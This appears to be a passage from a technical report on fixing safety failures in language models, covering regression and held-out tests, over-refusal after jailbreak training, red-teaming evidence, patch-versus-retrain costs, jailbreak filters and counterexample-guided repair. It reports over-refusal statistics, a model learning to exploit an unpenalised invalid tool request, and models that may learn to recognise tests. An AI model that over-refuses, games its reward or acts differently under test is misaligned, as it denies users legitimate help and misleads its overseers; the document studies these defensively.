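Reworded prompts still resemble the stored ones. To test whether a fix also works on less similar prompts, the developer can leave a whole type of failure out of training, such as requests disguised as translations, and then test the model on it. Holding out a random tenth of the stored prompts is a weaker test, because most of them will closely resemble prompts in the rest.

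In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods to reduce ten faults, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not trained against, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

Other training effects weaken as tests become less like the training data. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes training models on documents meant to make them either well aligned or misaligned. The two kinds of document had different effects on tests close to the training data, but led to similar results on chat tests. On tests in which the model acts as an agent, models trained on either kind did no differently from models with no extra training. A developer who had run only the tests closest to the training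 data would have expected a much broader effect.

A narrow fix is sometimes enough. Kutasov and colleagues think it makes sense to train directly on a specific jailbreak, but not on test dilemmas that represent a much broader fault. In the broader case, they first try to find the cause, then look for a fix that also improves results on a held-out test.

Held-out tests can accidentally lose their value if a developer generates the training scenarios in the same way as the test scenarios, because the model may learn to recognize tests. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (the CoT is the reasoning a model writes before it answers) warns of this risk when training on scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave.

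Holding out a type of failure also means the released model isn't trained on it. One solution is to train a trial model without the translation prompts and, if it handles them well, train the final model on everything. The trial gives evidence about the training method, but the final model still needs testing on some other type of failure.

### Harmless requests that resemble failures

If the stored failures are all jailbreaks, a model that refuses every request would pass every test described so far. The developer therefore also needs to test the model on harmless prompts that share the style or subject of those failures.

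Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, measured over-refusal after training a model on its own failures. They sampled 64 responses from Llama-3-8B-Instruct to each of 5,000 jailbreak prompts and kept the 2,388 prompts that produced both harmful and safe responses. They then trained the model on half of these prompts, paired with its own safe responses. In some runs they added an equal number of harmless prompts written in the style of jailbreaks, with helpful answers. The table gives results on separate test prompts, in percent:

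| Training data | Successful attacks | Refusals of harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks | Refusals of plain harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 11.5 | 22.4 | 4.5 |
| Plain harmless prompts only | 12.8 | 32.4 | 4.7 |
| Hardest half of the failures | 2.1 | 83.8 | 32.0 |
| Random half of the failures | 3.1 | 78.6 | 35.7 |
| Hardest half, with harmless look-alikes | 5.1 | 49.0 | 14.3 |
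| Random half, with harmless look-alikes | 7.9 | 30.0 | 16.7 |

Training on failures alone cut successful attacks by about nine percentage points but raised refusals of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones by about 60 points. Training on plain harmless prompts raised those refusals by only 10 points, so most of the increase came from the failures. Adding harmless look-alikes to the training data reversed part of the increase but let more attacks succeed. The model always chose its most probable next token in these tests, so the attack figures leave out failures that appear only on some tries.

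Stored failures contain plenty of harmless wording. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example that training a model to refuse a request for help creating a fake testimonial video can also teach it to refuse requests that contain "can you help me" or ask for a video.

This was measured on harmless versions of the training requests, which GPT-4o wrote by removing the harmful part of each. For example, a request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening it legally and securely. A Llama 3 model whose refusals had been removed refused 3.6% of the harmless versions before safety training and all of them after training on refusals alone. When harmless examples had 80% of the weight in the loss, it still refused 71.4%. It refused 45.4% of the loosest rewordings, such as how to obtain documents safely from an office.

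Developers can use the same procedure to build a test from their own stored failures, by removing the harm from each prompt and checking that the model helps with what remains. A low refusal rate on these prompts shows that the model distinguishes those failures from the most similar harmless requests, but not that it treats other sensitive subjects sensibly.

### Ordinary ability

Next, the developer should compare the old and new models on everyday tasks such as mathematics, programming and following instructions, counting refusals and wrong answers separately because they need different fixes. When Xue and colleagues trained their Llama 3 model on refusals and about 22,000 general instructions, it refused 95.8% of school mathematics problems. When they replaced the general instructions with 248 harmless examples made from the stored requests, it refused 1.0%. Attack success on one benchmark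 rose from 1.4% to 8.0%, but was still well below the 85.7% measured before safety training.

As the replay experiments by Ruellan and Benavides-Prado showed, good results on ordinary tasks can't replace the test of harmless look-alikes.

### A new search

The 300-case bound doesn't apply to attackers, because they don't choose prompts at random. Suppose one in 100,000 random requests contains a phrase that always makes the model fail. A random test of 300 requests has a 99.7% chance of missing the phrase, but an attacker who finds it can put it in every request. The last test is therefore a new round of red-teaming against the updated model, preferably including people or attack programs that didn't contribute to the store.

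Any failure a red-teamer finds is real, but finding none is harder to interpret. A red-teamer who writes 100 prompts, each based on the response to the last, has made one search, not 100 independent tests. Kaur shows that the strength of the evidence from an unsuccessful search depends on how often the same procedure succeeds against unsafe and acceptable models. If it succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, an unsuccessful search is nine times as likely with an acceptable model. If it instead succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, an unsuccessful search is only 1.5 times as likely.

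To estimate the first of these rates, the developer needs a model known to have the fault, and the model from before the update is an obvious choice. If the red team can't break that model in the same amount of time, its failure to break the new one is little evidence that the update fixed the fault. Even if the red team does break the old model, that result may overstate how effective the search is on the new one, since the failures that remain after a repair are probably harder to find.

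### From results to repairs

The tests together help to locate the problem. The causes in this table are the likeliest ones, and each needs the confirming test before the developer changes the training:

| Result | Likely cause | Test to confirm it | Change to try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old failures return | Forgetting: the latest training undid earlier fixes | Run the returned failures on each saved checkpoint, then repeat the update that broke them with old failures added | Replay old failures, especially those that returned |
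| Stored failures pass, but rewordings fail | The model learned the wording or the disguise instead of the reason for refusing | Change the request, disguise and language one at a time | Train on more varied examples, with answers that explain the refusal |
| The model refuses harmless requests | It learned to refuse harmless features of the stored failures | Remove the harm from stored prompts and compare refusals before and after the update | Add matched harmless requests with helpful answers, then measure attacks again |
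| Training accuracy holds, but held-out results fall | The model fits the store too narrowly, or its starting weights generalize badly | Train on the same data from an earlier checkpoint | If results recover, restart from that checkpoint or shrink and perturb the weights; if not, broaden the data or train for less time |

### Comparing a chain of patches with a full retraining

Small changes can build up over many patches without any single update failing a test. A developer who usually patches should therefore occasionally retrain from a fixed checkpoint on the whole store of failures and ordinary data, then compare the result with the current model. A third run, which starts from the current model and replays all the data, helps separate the effect of the old data from that of the starting weights.

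All three models should go through the same tests, with results for the stored failures broken down by the round in which each was added. Sending the models a large set of unlabelled requests and having people read the responses that don't match can also reveal differences that nobody thought to test for.

Some of the differences will be due to chance. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports a range of harmfulness scores across five models fine-tuned in similar ways on the same dataset. Two full retrainings with different random seeds give a baseline for comparison. If they disagree on 6% of requests, a patched model that disagrees with them on 7% has not drifted much. The severity of the differences matters as well as their frequency. In the paper's experiments, a fine-tuned version of GPT-4o-mini produced threats and insults that the original had not.

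Small differences in failure rates take many prompts to detect. Kaur calculates that a developer needs about 3,679 prompts per model for an 80% chance of telling a 1% failure rate from a 0.5% one. Giving both models the same prompts makes the comparison more sensitive, because the developer can focus on the prompts where only one model fails. Suppose the patched model alone fails on 12 prompts and the retrained model alone fails on 3. If the two were equally reliable, a split at least that uneven would occur about 3.5% of the time.

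## Cost per round and when to retrain

A developer who mostly patches still has to decide how often to do a full retraining. A patch takes about the same amount of compute in every round, while retraining takes more as the failure store grows. A simple way to compare them is to count the examples the model processes in one pass through the training data.

### Examples per pass

Suppose each round adds n new failures. A patch trains on n examples, so T rounds of patching cost nT. Retraining in round t uses all nt failures found so far, so retraining in every round costs

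n(1 + 2 + ... + T) = nT(T + 1)/2

With n = 1,000 and T = 50, patching costs 50,000 examples and retraining costs 1,275,000, which is 25.5 times as many.

If each retraining also includes B ordinary examples, they add BT to the total. With B = 100,000, fifty retrainings use 6,275,000 examples, of which 5 million are ordinary. A single retraining grows only from 101,000 examples in the first round to 150,000 in the fiftieth, so the store's growth matters little at first. By round 100 the store would be as large as the ordinary data, and after that it would make up most of each run.

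Retraining less often reduces the amount of training far more than trimming the store does. If the developer retrains in every tenth round, the five retrainings use 110,000, 120,000, 130,000, 140,000 and 150,000 examples. The 45 patches in between add 45,000, for a total of 695,000.

| Schedule over 50 rounds | Examples per pass |
|---|---|
| Patch on the newest failures | 50,000 |
| Patch, replaying 1,000 old failures each time | 99,000 |
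| Retrain every tenth round, patch in the others | 695,000 |
| Retrain every round on the store alone | 1,275,000 |
| Retrain every round on the store and ordinary data | 6,275,000 |

The compute per round also depends on the number of passes. Dai and colleagues trained their first image networks for 100 passes and usually updated them for 10. With those settings, retraining takes ten times as much compute per example as a patch. Continuing to train the last model on the whole store uses as many examples per pass as full retraining, but it can take much less compute if it needs fewer passes.

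A store of collected failures can grow slowly compared with the ordinary training data. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how Sangfor, a Chinese security company, updates a small model that screens prompts and responses for a larger one. Each round retrains this filter from its base model on all the data kept so far. The first version trained on about 200,000 records, and each of six updates added between 2,000 and 2,800. If the later versions also train on the original records, the training set for the sixth update is only 6% to 8% larger than the first.

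### Costs that the count leaves out

Training may take less than half the time in a round. One of Sangfor's rounds takes about 16 hours: two for people to confirm the threat and collect examples, five to generate training data, three to check it and six to train the filter on eight GPUs. Even if training were instant, the other steps would take ten hours. Some rounds also need a corrective stage of reinforcement learning, which adds about eight hours. These figures exclude the time before anyone notices the threat.

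Regression tests grow each round even if the developer only patches the model. In round 50, patching trains the model on 1,000 failures, but a regression test of the whole store covers 50,000. With 20 responses to each prompt, the model has to generate a million responses and a judge has to score them. Over all fifty rounds, the total is 25.5 million responses. A developer could test only a sample of the oldest failures after most patches, but might then notice a relapse late.

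Both methods take the same amount of human labeling time as long as the policy doesn't change, because people label each failure once. If three people each spend a minute on each of 1,000 new failures, the round takes 50 hours of their time. After a policy change, a developer who retrains on the whole store has many more failures to review, and reviewing 50,000 of them in the same way would take 2,500 hours.

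Reinforcement learning adds the cost of rollouts, the responses that the model generates during training. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on two models from the Chinese company Xiaomi, puts the cost of reinforcement learning at $2.6 million for the larger model, which has about a trillion parameters, and $0.9 million for the smaller one. For the larger model, generating responses accounted for 43.8% of the cost, updating the weights for 43.5% and grading for 12.7%. Each training step used 1,568 prompts, with 16 responses per prompt and roughly 110,000 to 150,000 tokens per response. A safety repair with short chat responses should cost far less than this training, which taught general skills such as programming.

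The gap between the two kinds of training also appears in smaller models. *Glasseek* (2026) describes training a 9-billion-parameter model to search for information. Training it to imitate example solutions took about 240 GPU-hours, while reinforcement learning took about 1,536, although it ran for only 100 steps of 16 prompts each. With a very large model, even a patch can take days. *MoE Proxy Models for Low-Cost Failure Reproduction and Diagnosis* (2026) reports that one step of reinforcement learning on DeepSeek-V3.2, a large open model, took about 50 minutes on 512 accelerator chips. At that rate, 100 steps would take about three and a half days and 43,000 chip-hours.

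The starting checkpoint determines how much of this work a retraining run repeats. Cursor, which makes programming software, says that 85% of the compute for its Composer 2.5 model went into further training and reinforcement learning on top of an open base model. Restarting from that base would repeat all of this additional training, while restarting from a later checkpoint would repeat only part of it.

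A developer must also pay for trial runs. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that the runs that produced released models took about 10% of research and development compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, and about 12% and 23% at the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax over slightly later periods. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and other research. These figures cover all model development, so the share for a safety update could be quite different. But a full retraining has more settings to choose than a small patch, and each trial costs more.

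### The cost of delay

While a developer retrains, attackers can keep using the failure. Dai and colleagues account for this in their definition of a successful defence, which allows a grace period, Δt, for recovering from a new attack. The model's loss must stay below a loose limit during the grace period and below a stricter one at all other times. They point out that retraining from scratch for every new attack would require a longer grace period.

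Both limits apply to the worst known attack on each input, so a patch that stops the new attack but lets an old one back in can still exceed them. The definition also has a gap, because the stricter limit never applies if new attacks keep arriving before the last grace period has ended. This could easily happen. Sangfor's filter faced 15 new threats in two months, about one every four days. If each repair took two weeks, three or four threats would be awaiting repair at any time.

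A made-up example shows how much a quick patch can help. Attackers try a new jailbreak 200 times a day, and it works 60% of the time. A patch takes one day and lowers the jailbreak's success rate to 5%. Full retraining takes 14 days and lowers it to 1%.

| Response | Successful attacks on day 1 | Days 2 to 14 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain only | 120 | 1,560 | 1,680 |
| Patch at once, then retrain | 120 | 130 | 250 |

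From day 15, the retrained model lets through two attacks a day, compared with ten for the patched one. But a developer who only retrained would have let through more attacks in total than one who only patched until about day 193, and by then both would have had many other failures to deal with. Patching is therefore the better first response here, even though retraining gives the better model.

Forgetting could reverse this result. If the patch made old jailbreaks work again, they would have to succeed more than 110 times a day between days 2 and 14 to cancel its benefit. That is possible if the old jailbreaks are widely known and the new one is not, so the developer should test the patched model on the stored failures before releasing it, even in an emergency.

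### Filters that developers can update quickly

The first repair can be an update to a separate filter, which many developers run to check prompts before the chat model answers them. The update leaves the chat model unchanged, so it can't cause forgetting there, and it is easy to undo. However, the chat model keeps the fault, so any prompt that gets past the filter can still trigger it.

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested how well a filter could learn from very few failures. Each defence received a handful of successful attacks from six families. A language model then wrote up to 1,000 variants for each family, keeping the style but changing the harmful request. The best defence fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter filter on these variants and on harmless prompts. After seeing one example from each family, it cut the success rate of similar attacks by 99.6% and of unseen,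 modified attacks by 93.6%.

Most of the improvement came from the variants. With one observed example per family, average attack success was about 12% without variants and about 1.3% with the largest number. Training sets with fewer variants repeated examples to reach the same size, so the improvement came from more varied examples rather than more training.

The filter blocked only slightly more ordinary prompts than before. But these prompts came from a general collection of ChatGPT conversations, and the filter had also trained on prompts from it. The result doesn't show how often the filter would block harmless requests that closely resemble the attacks.

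Peng and colleagues caution that a quick response is enough only if the developer finds the failure early and each occurrence does limited harm. If a single answer could cause a disaster, even a fast repair comes too late. A developer in that position needs strong defences before release and may have to switch off the affected feature during the repair.

*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) tested such updates over a longer period, using about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated over ten months of 2023. A filter trained on the first month and never updated caught 95.8% of the jailbreaks when set to flag 0.1% of harmless prompts. Retraining every week on all the data so far raised this to 99.7%. The result was the same whether the new labels were correct or were the filter's own predictions, so the updates needed no new human labels on this dataset.

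When the filter started with a month of human-labelled data, monthly retraining did as well as weekly retraining on the last month of prompts. The interval mattered more when the filter started with only a week of human labels and then labelled its own data. When allowed to flag 0.3% of harmless prompts, it caught 97.3% of jailbreaks with weekly updates, 95.6% with monthly updates and 95.5% with none. With correct labels, it caught 99.8% on either schedule. Frequent updates therefore partly made up for poor labels, though Piet and colleagues ran these comparisons only once.

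Self-labelling also depends on attacks changing slowly. The updated filter caught only 10% and 14% of successful attacks from two automated methods that were not in its data. A second monitor, which tests whether a suspicious prompt also makes a model answer other harmful requests, caught 51% and 79%. A developer could use this kind of monitor to find new types of failure for people to check and add to the store.

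By 2026, Ming and colleagues were describing full retraining as a routine way to update a commercial filter. Sangfor's filter has only 1.7 billion parameters, so the company can retrain it from the base model in hours and doesn't have to choose between a quick repair and a complete one. The system repaired the filter's failures on 14 of the 15 new threats with little human work and passed the other threat to Sangfor's staff after two failed attempts. On the first of the six threats that Ming and colleagues studied in detail, the filter's F1 score was 96.7 just after the repair and still 96.2 five updates later.

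They also compared this system with AdaptiveGuard, which patches its current filter by training a small set of added weights. Patching was sometimes faster. On the four threats for which AdaptiveGuard updated itself, it scored about 3 to 12 points lower than Sangfor's final filter. It never updated on the other two because its detector did not flag the prompts as unusual. The two systems differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap comes from patching.

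Both studies tried to train on less data and found that easy examples are worth keeping. When Piet and colleagues retrained on only the half of the data the filter was least certain about, it caught 97.8% of jailbreaks instead of 99.8%, at a 1% false alarm rate. That result was slightly worse than never updating the filter. Ming and colleagues kept every new example that the current filter got wrong or was unsure about, plus some of the easy ones. On two threats, this matched or beat training on all 4,000 new examples while using only 2,740 and 2,235 of them. Leaving out all the easy examples lowered the F1 score by 8 to 9 points. If a system retrains on everything, leaving an example out saves time in every later round.

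Some filters store new attacks outside the model's weights. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes one that searches for public jailbreak datasets, for instance weekly or monthly, and adds their prompts and responses to its knowledge bases. It chooses datasets partly by popularity, which is weak evidence that their labels are right. Ming and colleagues argue that filters that look up stored attacks often miss variations on them. In their own system, a person confirms each new threat before an update begins, partly to make it harder for attackers to add bad examples to the training data.

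A main model can also be updated quickly, but mistakes then spread quickly too. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how Cursor trains its programming model on users' reactions and releases a new version as often as every five hours, after testing for regressions. At first, the system discarded any example in which the model made an invalid request to a software tool. Because these requests brought no penalty, the model learned to make them on tasks where it would probably fail. Cursor fixed this by counting such examples as failures. A flaw in the reward can reach users within hours, and regression tests will miss it unless they measure the behaviour it affects.

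### Patching at once and retraining later

These results support a schedule in stages, which starts with the changes that are quickest to make and easiest to undo.

1. Within hours, confirm the failure, generate variants and harmless look-alikes, and update the filter.
2. Within days, patch the main model on the new failures, with a sample of old ones and the look-alikes. Release it only if it passes the tests on stored failures and harmless requests.
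3. When a trigger occurs, retrain from a fixed checkpoint on the whole store and the ordinary data. Release the new model if it does better than the patched one on the same tests.

New failures will arrive during retraining. If retraining starts after round 10 and finishes after round 12, the new model won't have trained on the failures from rounds 11 and 12. The developer has to add them in a patch before release, or the new model may bring back failures that users of the old model no longer see. The filter should keep its updates until the new model has passed its tests.

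Sangfor's rules for releasing an update are a useful model for deciding when to retrain. An updated filter goes into use if its F1 score is at least 95 on the new threat and has fallen by no more than 5 points on any earlier one. If the score on the new threat is below 90, the system generates new training data. In all other cases, it tries a corrective stage of reinforcement learning. After a second failure, people take over.

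A developer who applies several patches in a row should measure any drop in score from the last fully retrained model as well as from the previous patch. Ten patches that each lower the score by 4 points would all pass a 5-point limit, but together they would lower it by 40 points. The limits below are examples, and developers should set their own according to how serious the failures are and how much test results vary by chance.

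| Trigger for full retraining | Example of a limit | Why another patch may not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Old failures return | Any earlier type is 5 points worse than after the last retraining | Patches may keep undoing one another |
| The model refuses more harmless requests | Refusals of look-alikes are 5 points above the last retrained model | Each patch may add too few refusals to fail its own test |
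| Patches don't work | Two failed attempts at the same failure | The current weights may be a poor starting point |
| Old labels turn out to be wrong, or the policy changes | More than 1% of the store needs new labels | The model has already learned from the old labels |
| Many patches have built up | Ten rounds since the last retraining | The tests may not cover everything that has changed |
| A new base model is ready | Any planned replacement | The new model needs training on the store anyway |

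If none of the other triggers occurs first, the best interval between retrainings depends on how quickly patches make the model worse. Let R be the cost of one retraining. Suppose that each patch adds a cost d, from relapses and needless refusals, to its own round and every later round until the next retraining. If the developer retrains every k rounds, the average cost per round, leaving out the patches' own training cost, is

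R/k + d(k − 1)/2

The total per round is lowest when the retraining interval is k = √(2R/d) rounds. In the earlier example, the five retrainings used an average of 130,000 examples each, so an interval of ten rounds is best if d is equivalent to about 2,600 training examples. If retraining took four times as many examples, the best interval would double to twenty rounds. A developer can estimate d only roughly, by comparing the patched model with the new one after each retraining, and should shorten the interval if the patched model is much worse.

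## Whether the cycle of failures and fixes ends

If a learner has only finitely many hypotheses and always fits every stored failure, new failures must eventually run out. Anyone who schedules patches and retrainings assumes that they will keep arriving.

### A finite set of hypotheses

Suppose a finite set H contains at least one hypothesis that is right on every input. In each round, the learner picks a hypothesis from H that is consistent with all the stored examples, and a verifier returns a counterexample if there is one. Storing that counterexample rules out the current hypothesis. As long as the stored answers are right, a correct hypothesis is never ruled out, so the cycle ends after at most |H| − 1 counterexamples.

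A learner that fits only the newest failure may never finish. Suppose hypothesis a fails only on x₁, b fails only on x₂, and c never fails. The learner starts with a, which fails on x₁. Both b and c are right on x₁, and the learner picks b. When b fails on x₂, the learner goes back to a, which is right there, as is c. It can switch between a and b forever. A learner that stores both failures has to pick c.

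The loop is possible but not certain. If each update landed at random on one of the two hypotheses that fit, it would reach c half the time, and reaching c would take two updates on average. But a patch tends to end at a solution near the current weights rather than a random one, and the nearest solution may be wrong every time, as with the linear patches that never approach a joint solution.

Remembering a few recent failures doesn't rule out a loop either. If k + 1 wrong hypotheses each fail on a different input, a learner that remembers only the last k failures can cycle through all of them. A learner that stores no failures can still be sure to finish if it works through a fixed list of hypotheses, moving to the next one whenever the current one fails and remembering only its place in the list. The cycle ends because the learner never returns to a hypothesis that has already failed, which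 patching a neural network doesn't guarantee.

For a large network, the limit of |H| − 1 is too high to be useful. A model with 8 billion 16-bit weights has 2 to the power of 128 billion possible settings. Many settings behave identically, but even if every counterexample ruled out half of the remaining settings, getting down to one could take 128 billion counterexamples. The number of possible prompts gives another limit, because a learner that stays consistent with its store never fails on the same prompt twice, so the cycle must end once the store holds every prompt. That limit is also too high to be useful, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ prompts of just ten tokens.

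No much lower limit holds for every set of hypotheses, either. If one model in a set is correct and each of the others fails on its own secret phrase, a learner needs every one of those phrases to rule out all the wrong models, although a lucky guess could end the cycle at once. Jha and Seshia show that a learner can't identify every possible target from fewer examples than the teaching dimension, which is the number that a helpful teacher needs to identify the hardest hypothesis in a set. In the secret-phrase case, the teaching dimension is |H| − 1. They also prove that finding the correct hypothesis with the fewest possible queries is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it efficiently in every case.

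### Infinitely many programs

With infinitely many candidates, the simple proof no longer works, and whether the learner succeeds can depend on its memory and on the counterexamples it receives. Jha and Seshia represent each program by the set of whole numbers it accepts. The learner receives a stream in which every number in the target set eventually appears. It can also propose a set, and the verifier looks for a number in that set that isn't in the target. The learner succeeds if it settles on the right set after finitely many steps, even if it can't detect that it has settled.

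They compare a verifier that may return any counterexample with three more restricted ones. The table shows how each restriction changes which families of programs a learner can master:

| Counterexamples returned | Learner with limited memory | Learner with unlimited memory |
|---|---|---|
| Only the smallest | No change | No change |
| Only those below a fixed limit | Fewer families | Fewer families |
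| Only those below the largest target number shown so far | Some families gained, others lost | Fewer families |

Smaller counterexamples don't help the learner because it can find them itself. If the verifier returns 50, the learner can propose the sets {0}, {1}, {2} and so on until the verifier rejects one. This takes extra queries, but speed isn't part of the comparison.

Limiting the size of counterexamples can keep the learner from correcting a wrong guess. Suppose the target is either all the whole numbers or the numbers from 0 up to some unknown maximum. With an unrestricted verifier, the learner first proposes all the whole numbers. If a counterexample shows that there is a maximum, the learner from then on guesses the largest number it has seen. But if the maximum is 5,000 and the verifier returns only counterexamples below 1,000, it can't return any to the first proposal, because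 they are all above 5,000. More memory can't make up for the missing counterexample. A red team that tests only short prompts has the same problem with a model that fails on long ones.

The learner with limited memory keeps its current program and a fixed amount of other information, but not the list of examples. This limit is generous, since a program of any length counts as one unit. The learner must also stay consistent with every example it has seen, which a patch does not have to do.

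In this setting, a verifier that tracks the largest target number shown can make up for some of what the learner has forgotten. The learner can use the verifier's answers to work out how far the earlier examples extended, then test the numbers in that range one by one. A learner with unlimited memory doesn't need this help because it still has the examples. According to Jha and Seshia's results, it can therefore learn some families that a limited-memory learner with the same unrestricted verifier cannot.

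### Repairing neural networks

Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023), in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, ask whether the cycle ends when the learner is a neural network and the inputs are real numbers. In each round, the learner solves this problem:

minimize J(θ) subject to f(θ, xᵢ) ≥ 0 for i = 1, …, N

Here θ is the network's weights, J is a measure such as the ordinary training loss, and x₁ to x_N are the stored counterexamples. f is zero or positive when the network's output for an input is acceptable. A verifier then looks for the allowed input with the lowest value of f. If that value is negative, the input becomes a new counterexample with its own constraint. Otherwise, the cycle ends, and the weights also solve the full problem, which has a constraint for every allowed input.

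| Model and allowed inputs | Counterexample returned | Does the cycle always end? |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model, bounded region with flat sides | Worst | Yes |
| Linear classifier or single ReLU neuron, a fixed range for each input | Worst | Yes |
| Neural network, bounded inputs | Worst | Unknown |
| Neural network, unbounded inputs | Worst | No |
| Any model | Arbitrary | No |

A ReLU neuron outputs a weighted sum of its inputs if the sum is positive and zero otherwise. For the linear models and single neurons in the table, there is always a worst counterexample at a corner of the allowed region. The region has finitely many corners, and a corner in the store can't fail again, so the cycle ends. The cycle may still take a long time, because a box with 5 inputs has 32 corners and one with 784 inputs, the number of pixels in a small image, has about 10²³⁶.

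With unbounded inputs, the cycle can run forever even though the learner fits every stored failure. In one of Boetius and colleagues' examples, the model has a single weight θ, the learner minimizes max(0, −θ), and the constraint for every real number x is

max(0, θ − x) + max(0, −θ) ≥ 1

Suppose the learner starts at θ = 0 and the verifier returns x = 0. The best repair for this x is any θ of at least 1, so the learner moves to 1. The verifier then returns x = 1, the learner moves to 2, and so on without end. The best weight that satisfies the constraint for every x is θ = −1, but each repair moves the learner further from it.

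Arbitrary counterexamples can cause the same problem when the inputs are bounded. Suppose the learner must find the smallest θ that is at least as large as every x between 0 and 1. The worst counterexample is x = 1, which gives the right answer immediately. But a verifier that stops at the first counterexample it finds could return 1/6, then 1/4, 3/10, 1/3 and so on, approaching 1/2. The learner raises θ to each new value but never reaches 1/2.

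A small margin fixes this example. If the learner has to set θ at least 0.01 above each counterexample, every round raises θ by more than 0.01, and the cycle ends within 100 rounds. The same reasoning works for a neural network with bounded inputs if three conditions hold:

- The learner has to make f at least ε, a small positive number, on every stored failure.
- It can always find weights that do this.
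- For all the weights it may use, moving an input by a distance s changes f by at most L·s.

The value of f is negative at a new counterexample and at least ε at every stored one, so the new one must be more than ε/L away from all the others. A bounded region has room for only finitely many counterexamples spaced this far apart. If L/ε is 100 and each input ranges from 0 to 1, the limit is 100⁵ (10 billion) counterexamples for 5 inputs and 10¹⁵⁶⁸ for 784 inputs. The case that Boetius and colleagues left open has no margin and no limit on the weights, so this argument doesn't settle it. *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics* (2024) applies the same cycle to policies trained by reinforcement learning, again with no general guarantee that it ends.

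### What happened in experiments

Boetius and colleagues also repaired small real networks and compared searches for the worst counterexample with searches that stopped at the first one. In one test, they repaired 34 networks from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. These networks score five steering instructions, and all 34 broke a rule about what to advise when another aircraft is slow and far away.

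Stopping at the first counterexample worked better, despite the theory. It repaired all 34 networks within three hours each, while searching for the worst counterexample repaired 28. In 50 attempts to repair a network that reads handwritten digits, it succeeded every time, and the other search succeeded 48 times. Using the worst counterexample often took fewer rounds, but finding it took so long that the whole repair was usually slower. The repaired networks were almost equally accurate with either search.

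Neither search showed any sign of an endless cycle. Failed repairs either ran out of time or could not fix the counterexamples already stored. The repair method also required a margin of 0.0001, which may have helped, but the paper leaves open why the cycle ends in practice.

Some repairs fail because no choice of weights can meet the requirement. In another experiment, linear models had to predict the position of a number in a sorted list to within 100 places. Since the worst cases are always at the ends of a range, Boetius and colleagues could write down every constraint that mattered and solve the problem exactly. They found that 72% of the models could meet the requirement, and that more counterexamples could not have helped the other 28%. Relaxing the requirement to 150 places raised the share to 97%. A developer whose cycle doesn't end may therefore need a larger model or a looser requirement.

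### How much a learner has to remember

In continual learning, a model learns a series of tasks one after another. Knoblauch, Husain and Diethe (2020), in *Optimal Continual Learning has Perfect Memory and is NP-hard*, study how much a learner must remember to meet a fixed standard on every task so far, whatever tasks come next. They show that it generally needs "perfect memory". The learner must be able to reconstruct at least one solution from every group of equally good solutions that it hasn't yet ruled out, which is not the same as keeping all the data.

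In the example with hypotheses a, b and c, a learner that has moved from a to b has to remember that a is wrong, or it may go back to a when b fails. The theorem assumes that the possible tasks are varied enough to single out any group of solutions. If a developer knew that later failures would all resemble earlier ones, the learner might need to remember less.

The claim that the problem is NP-hard matters less for a developer who stores past failures. Knoblauch and colleagues illustrate the claim with a linear model whose predictions must all be within a fixed distance of the right answers. But if the learner keeps all the examples, linear programming can find suitable weights for this model in polynomial time.

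Chen, Papadimitriou and Peng (2022), in *Memory Bounds for Continual Learning*, put a number on the memory needed. Their learner goes through k tasks once, drawing as many examples from each as it likes, and at the end must have an error rate of at most ε on every task. They assume that a single hypothesis is right on all the tasks. For some sets of hypotheses, any such learner needs memory of at least the order of

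k · d · b / ε bits

where b is the number of bits in one input and d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the hypotheses can label in every possible way. The memory therefore grows in proportion to the number of tasks. In the proof, the final task makes one earlier task matter, and the learner can't know in advance which one. A developer who patches a model is in a similar position, not knowing which old failures a later patch will disturb.

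Going through the tasks several times greatly reduces the memory needed. Chen and colleagues give a method that makes c passes and needs about (k/ε)^(2/c) · d · b bits, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For 100 tasks and an error rate of 1%, the factor in front of d · b is 10,000 in the lower bound for a single pass, but 100 for the method with four passes and 10 with eight. The method's final answer can combine several hypotheses. If the learner must give a single hypothesis from the original set, the memory needed can still grow in proportion to the number of tasks.

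This is a worst-case result about average error, so it doesn't show how many jailbreaks a particular language model can learn to refuse. It also applies only to what the learner carries from one task to the next. A developer can keep the old failures on disk, where 50,000 entries of 10 kilobytes each take up 500 megabytes, and replay them as often as needed. The memory limits mainly affect developers who delete old failures and rely on the weights to preserve the fixes.

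### Proving that no failures remain

The cycle ends only when no failures remain, but a developer may stop earlier because a search found none. Boetius and colleagues distinguish verifiers, which always find a counterexample if one exists, from falsifiers, which are often faster but can miss some. A verifier that finds no counterexample therefore proves that none exists. One falsifier they tried, a standard attack that follows the network's gradients, sped up many of the digit repairs but generally found no counterexamples in the aircraft networks. All 34 of those networks were faulty, so a developer who relied on that attack would generally have stopped before making any repairs.

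*SpecRepair* (Bauer-Marquart, Boetius and colleagues, 2021) repairs a network using a fast search that can miss failures, and calls a verifier when the search finds none. If the verifier finds a counterexample, the repair continues. The cycle ends when the verifier proves that the network is safe or when the tool reaches a fixed number of repair steps, which leaves safety unproven.

Even a proof covers only the property someone wrote down. Each repair of the digit network came with a proof that small changes to 25 particular images would not change how the network classified them. The proof did not cover other images or larger changes to those 25.

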